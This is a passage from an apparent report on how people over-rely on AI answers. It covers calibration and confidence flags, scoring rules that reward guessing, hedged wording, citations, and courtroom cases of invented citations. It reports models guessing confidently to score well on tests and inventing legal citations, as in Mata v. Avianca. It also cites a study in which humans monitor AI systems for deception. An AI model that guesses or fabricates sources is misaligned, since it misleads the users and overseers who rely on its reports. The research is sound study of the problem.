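People were somewhat more careful when errors cost them money. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those who could use AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They also declined to answer more often (8% against 2%) and got more answers right (16% against 11%). This fits the checking rule, under which a larger loss justifies more care. But people with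 the same incentives and no AI declined 41% of the time, so the money offset only a small part of AI's effect on how often people declined.

Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect. With no money at stake, people declined 35% of the time when they saw no advice and 1% of the time when they saw it.

### The same help on right and wrong answers

Advice that is usually wrong will make most people less accurate, but real models are often right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI system was being deceptive and whether its plans were unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer from three people. Some people worked alone, some saw three possible answers with reasons from Anthropic's Sonnet model, and some worked through a version of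 the task that Google's Gemini had split into smaller parts and partly filled in.

| Questions | Alone | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% right | 20.6% | not applicable |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% right | not applicable | 21.8% |
| All questions | 62.5% right | 61.7% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the questions the models got right, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. On average, using the models replaced some human errors with model errors.

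Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a test of spotting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues shuffled the suggestions and hid the model's confidence, so people weren't just choosing the answer at the top. People may have found the reasons given for the wrong answer more convincing, or been inclined to make the same mistake themselves.

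This comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. The researchers also used the answer a model gave on its own to judge whether it was right, and that answer could differ from the advice people saw. They did not test how people's behaviour changes as a model improves.

If the differences with Sonnet were causal, greater accuracy would probably still make its help more useful overall. Sonnet was right on about 65% of the questions. Suppose it were right on 90%, and people continued to gain 7.3 percentage points on those questions. Even if they got all the other questions wrong, their overall accuracy would be about 3 percentage points higher than if they had worked alone.

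## Stated uncertainty and citations as remedies

Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence from the people it advised, so those people had little basis for deciding which suggestions to doubt. A model can help by saying how sure it is of an answer or by citing a source. Both remedies are meant to let users judge each answer separately instead of trusting or doubting the model as a whole.

Suppose 30 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. The model flags 100 answers as uncertain, including 24 of the 30 errors. A user who checks only the flagged answers, with a check that catches 80% of errors, misses about 11 errors instead of 30. The table uses the earlier figures of 2 minutes per check and 60 minutes lost per uncaught error.

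| What the user checks | Checks | Uncaught errors | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 30 hours |
| 100 answers at random | 100 | about 28 | 31 hours |
| The 100 flagged answers | 100 | about 11 | 14 hours |
| Everything | 1,000 | 6 | 39 hours |

When an average of 3% of answers are wrong, checking every answer takes more time than it saves. But 24% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with only 0.7% of the others, so the flagged ones are well worth checking. Good flags can therefore keep people checking even when a model is very accurate. But if a careful user who used to check every answer starts checking only the flagged ones, uncaught errors rise from 6 to about 11.

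### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 970 of 1,000 answers right and attaches "97% sure" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its user has no reason to check one answer before another. Flagging the answers most likely to be wrong therefore requires discrimination. In the example above, a model with both calibration and discrimination would give the flagged answers an average confidence of 76% and the others 99.3%.

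Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, a co-author of OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate, said in a talk that models that have just finished their first stage of training "are calibrated and can't tell fact from fiction". For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday can correctly give each date a 1-in-365 chance. Those probabilities are well calibrated but don't help identify the birthday.

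More knowledge does not always make it easier for a model to state its uncertainty accurately. OpenAI pointed out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

A model could avoid many hallucinations by abstaining, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argued that most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

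Training on human ratings can have the same effect because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

OpenAI proposed that tests announce a confidence target, *t*, in their instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

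*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

A model should answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, exceeds the target, *t*, because only then is its expected score from answering above zero. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%. At a target of zero, wrong answers carry no penalty, as in ordinary grading. Some exams use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

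The rule would change how OpenAI's two small models compare on SimpleQA. Their published results give these scores per 100 questions:

| Model | No penalty | Lose 1 point per error | Lose 3 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older model scores slightly higher than the newer one under ordinary grading but much lower under either penalty. Even the newer one would do worse than a model that never answered. But the prompts didn't mention a penalty, and the models might have abstained more if they had. OpenAI therefore wants tests to state the target. Testers could then raise it and see whether the model drops the answers most likely to be wrong, which requires discrimination as well as calibration.

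The main tests have been slow to change. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues still described accuracy as the dominant kind of headline score when they published a version of the argument in *Nature* (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). Specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards, so Kalai and colleagues suggested adding announced penalties for errors to existing tests.

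AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate as well as accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, but it gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the questions it didn't get right. That is more than a third of all the questions, so the most accurate model on the test also guessed often.

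*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) proposed changing the rewards used in training so that models learn to reason about their uncertainty, not only to give right answers. The high abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that developers can get models to abstain more often, although this model lost a little accuracy.

### How people respond to stated confidence

Confident wording has been a poor guide to accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to include phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely" in their answers to 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Those of the two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time.

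GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it hedged, and the Llama models were about equally accurate either way. The wording also depended heavily on the language: 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty in Japanese, while 80% expressed strong certainty in Mandarin. These models date from 2024, and the wording of newer ones may track accuracy better, but a user who relied on wording like this to decide which answers to check would do little better than someone checking at random.

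Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to the wording. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions, each with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. People relied less on the model when it hedged, so stated uncertainty can prompt checking. But people tend to rely most on plain answers with no expression of confidence, even more than on strongly worded ones, and models usually give plain answers unless a user asks them to express their confidence.

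The same participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. This cancelled out the protection that Japanese speakers might have gained from models hedging more often in Japanese. The experiment isolates the effect of wording, but participants never saw the full answers, so it can't show how people weigh a hedge against an answer that looks right.

OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 system card that hedging could worsen overreliance, because users may come to trust a model that seems cautious. If a model sometimes admits doubt, users may assume it has checked every answer it gives without a hedge. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) raised the same possibility, and Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which medium levels of stated uncertainty increased trust.

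OpenAI also warned that users might pay less attention to hedges over time. In the flagging example, a user who grew tired of the flags and checked only half of them would miss about 20 errors instead of 11.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* tested hedging with people who answered medical questions and could consult other sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report that web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

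Results are more encouraging for confidence statements that reflect the model's internal confidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, cites work in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. However, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current models could not reliably express uncertainty.

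### What a citation has to do

A citation lets users check an answer against an outside source. This works only if the source exists and the user reads it and notices when it doesn't support the claim. Newer models rarely invent references in literature reviews, so for many users the bigger risk is now a real source that doesn't support the claim.

Real sources do not guarantee a correct answer. Many legal research tools retrieve documents from a database before answering, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from such tools.

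Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. After the other side complained of fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a new version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed those false descriptions.

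Many people don't check a chatbot's answers at all. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants were free to search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked, and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. The people who most need to open citations may therefore be the least inclined to do so.

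Checking didn't always help either. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

Citations might even make readers who don't open them less likely to catch errors. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that make a model seem authoritative, along with structured answers and a confident tone. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers catch 20% of wrong answers without citations. When citations are added, readers who open them catch 80%, but those who don't are reassured and catch only 12%. If one reader in twenty opens the source, the overall catch rate falls to about 15%. If one in four does, it rises to 29%. Citations help in this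 case only if more than about 12% of readers open them.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging than this worry suggests. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source citations tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The reviewers suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. But one study of source-focused measures found that they made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. Few of the studies directly measured whether people checked answers, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from people opening the sources.

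### Invented citations in court

Court filings offer a real-world test of citations, because judges and opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

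People often check a model's answer by asking the same model again, which is a poor check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a model and watched 77 people work with it. Some of those who relied on it heavily hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the misinformation.

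*Mata* is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin had recorded 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

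Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case that apparently came from an AI answer during a web search.

The database's running total can only rise, even if the problem is shrinking. New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributed the fall largely to better models and tools and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases from recent months.

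Neither the total nor the quarterly figures give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The number of recorded cases depends on

filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court identifies.

If AI use doubles while the share of AI-assisted filings with invented material falls by a third, the number of such filings still rises by a third. AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented cases, which would raise the count even if the filings hadn't changed.

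The database shows that some people file citations without opening the sources, even when a mistake can lead to a fine. It can't show whether people became less careful as models improved. Like user complaints, it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed, which probably include many false descriptions of real cases.

### Warnings, commitment and feedback

Other measures try to make people more careful without marking particular answers. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. Designers can also make users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, but Liu and colleagues note that measures that force people to think add mental effort and can lead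 them to reject correct advice. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, timely feedback protected confident students from an adviser with a bad record but left them more open to one with a perfect record.

Rejecting correct answers becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because there are more correct answers to reject. If 970 of 1,000 answers are right, a warning that makes users reject an extra 20% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones would prevent 6 errors but lose about 19 correct answers.
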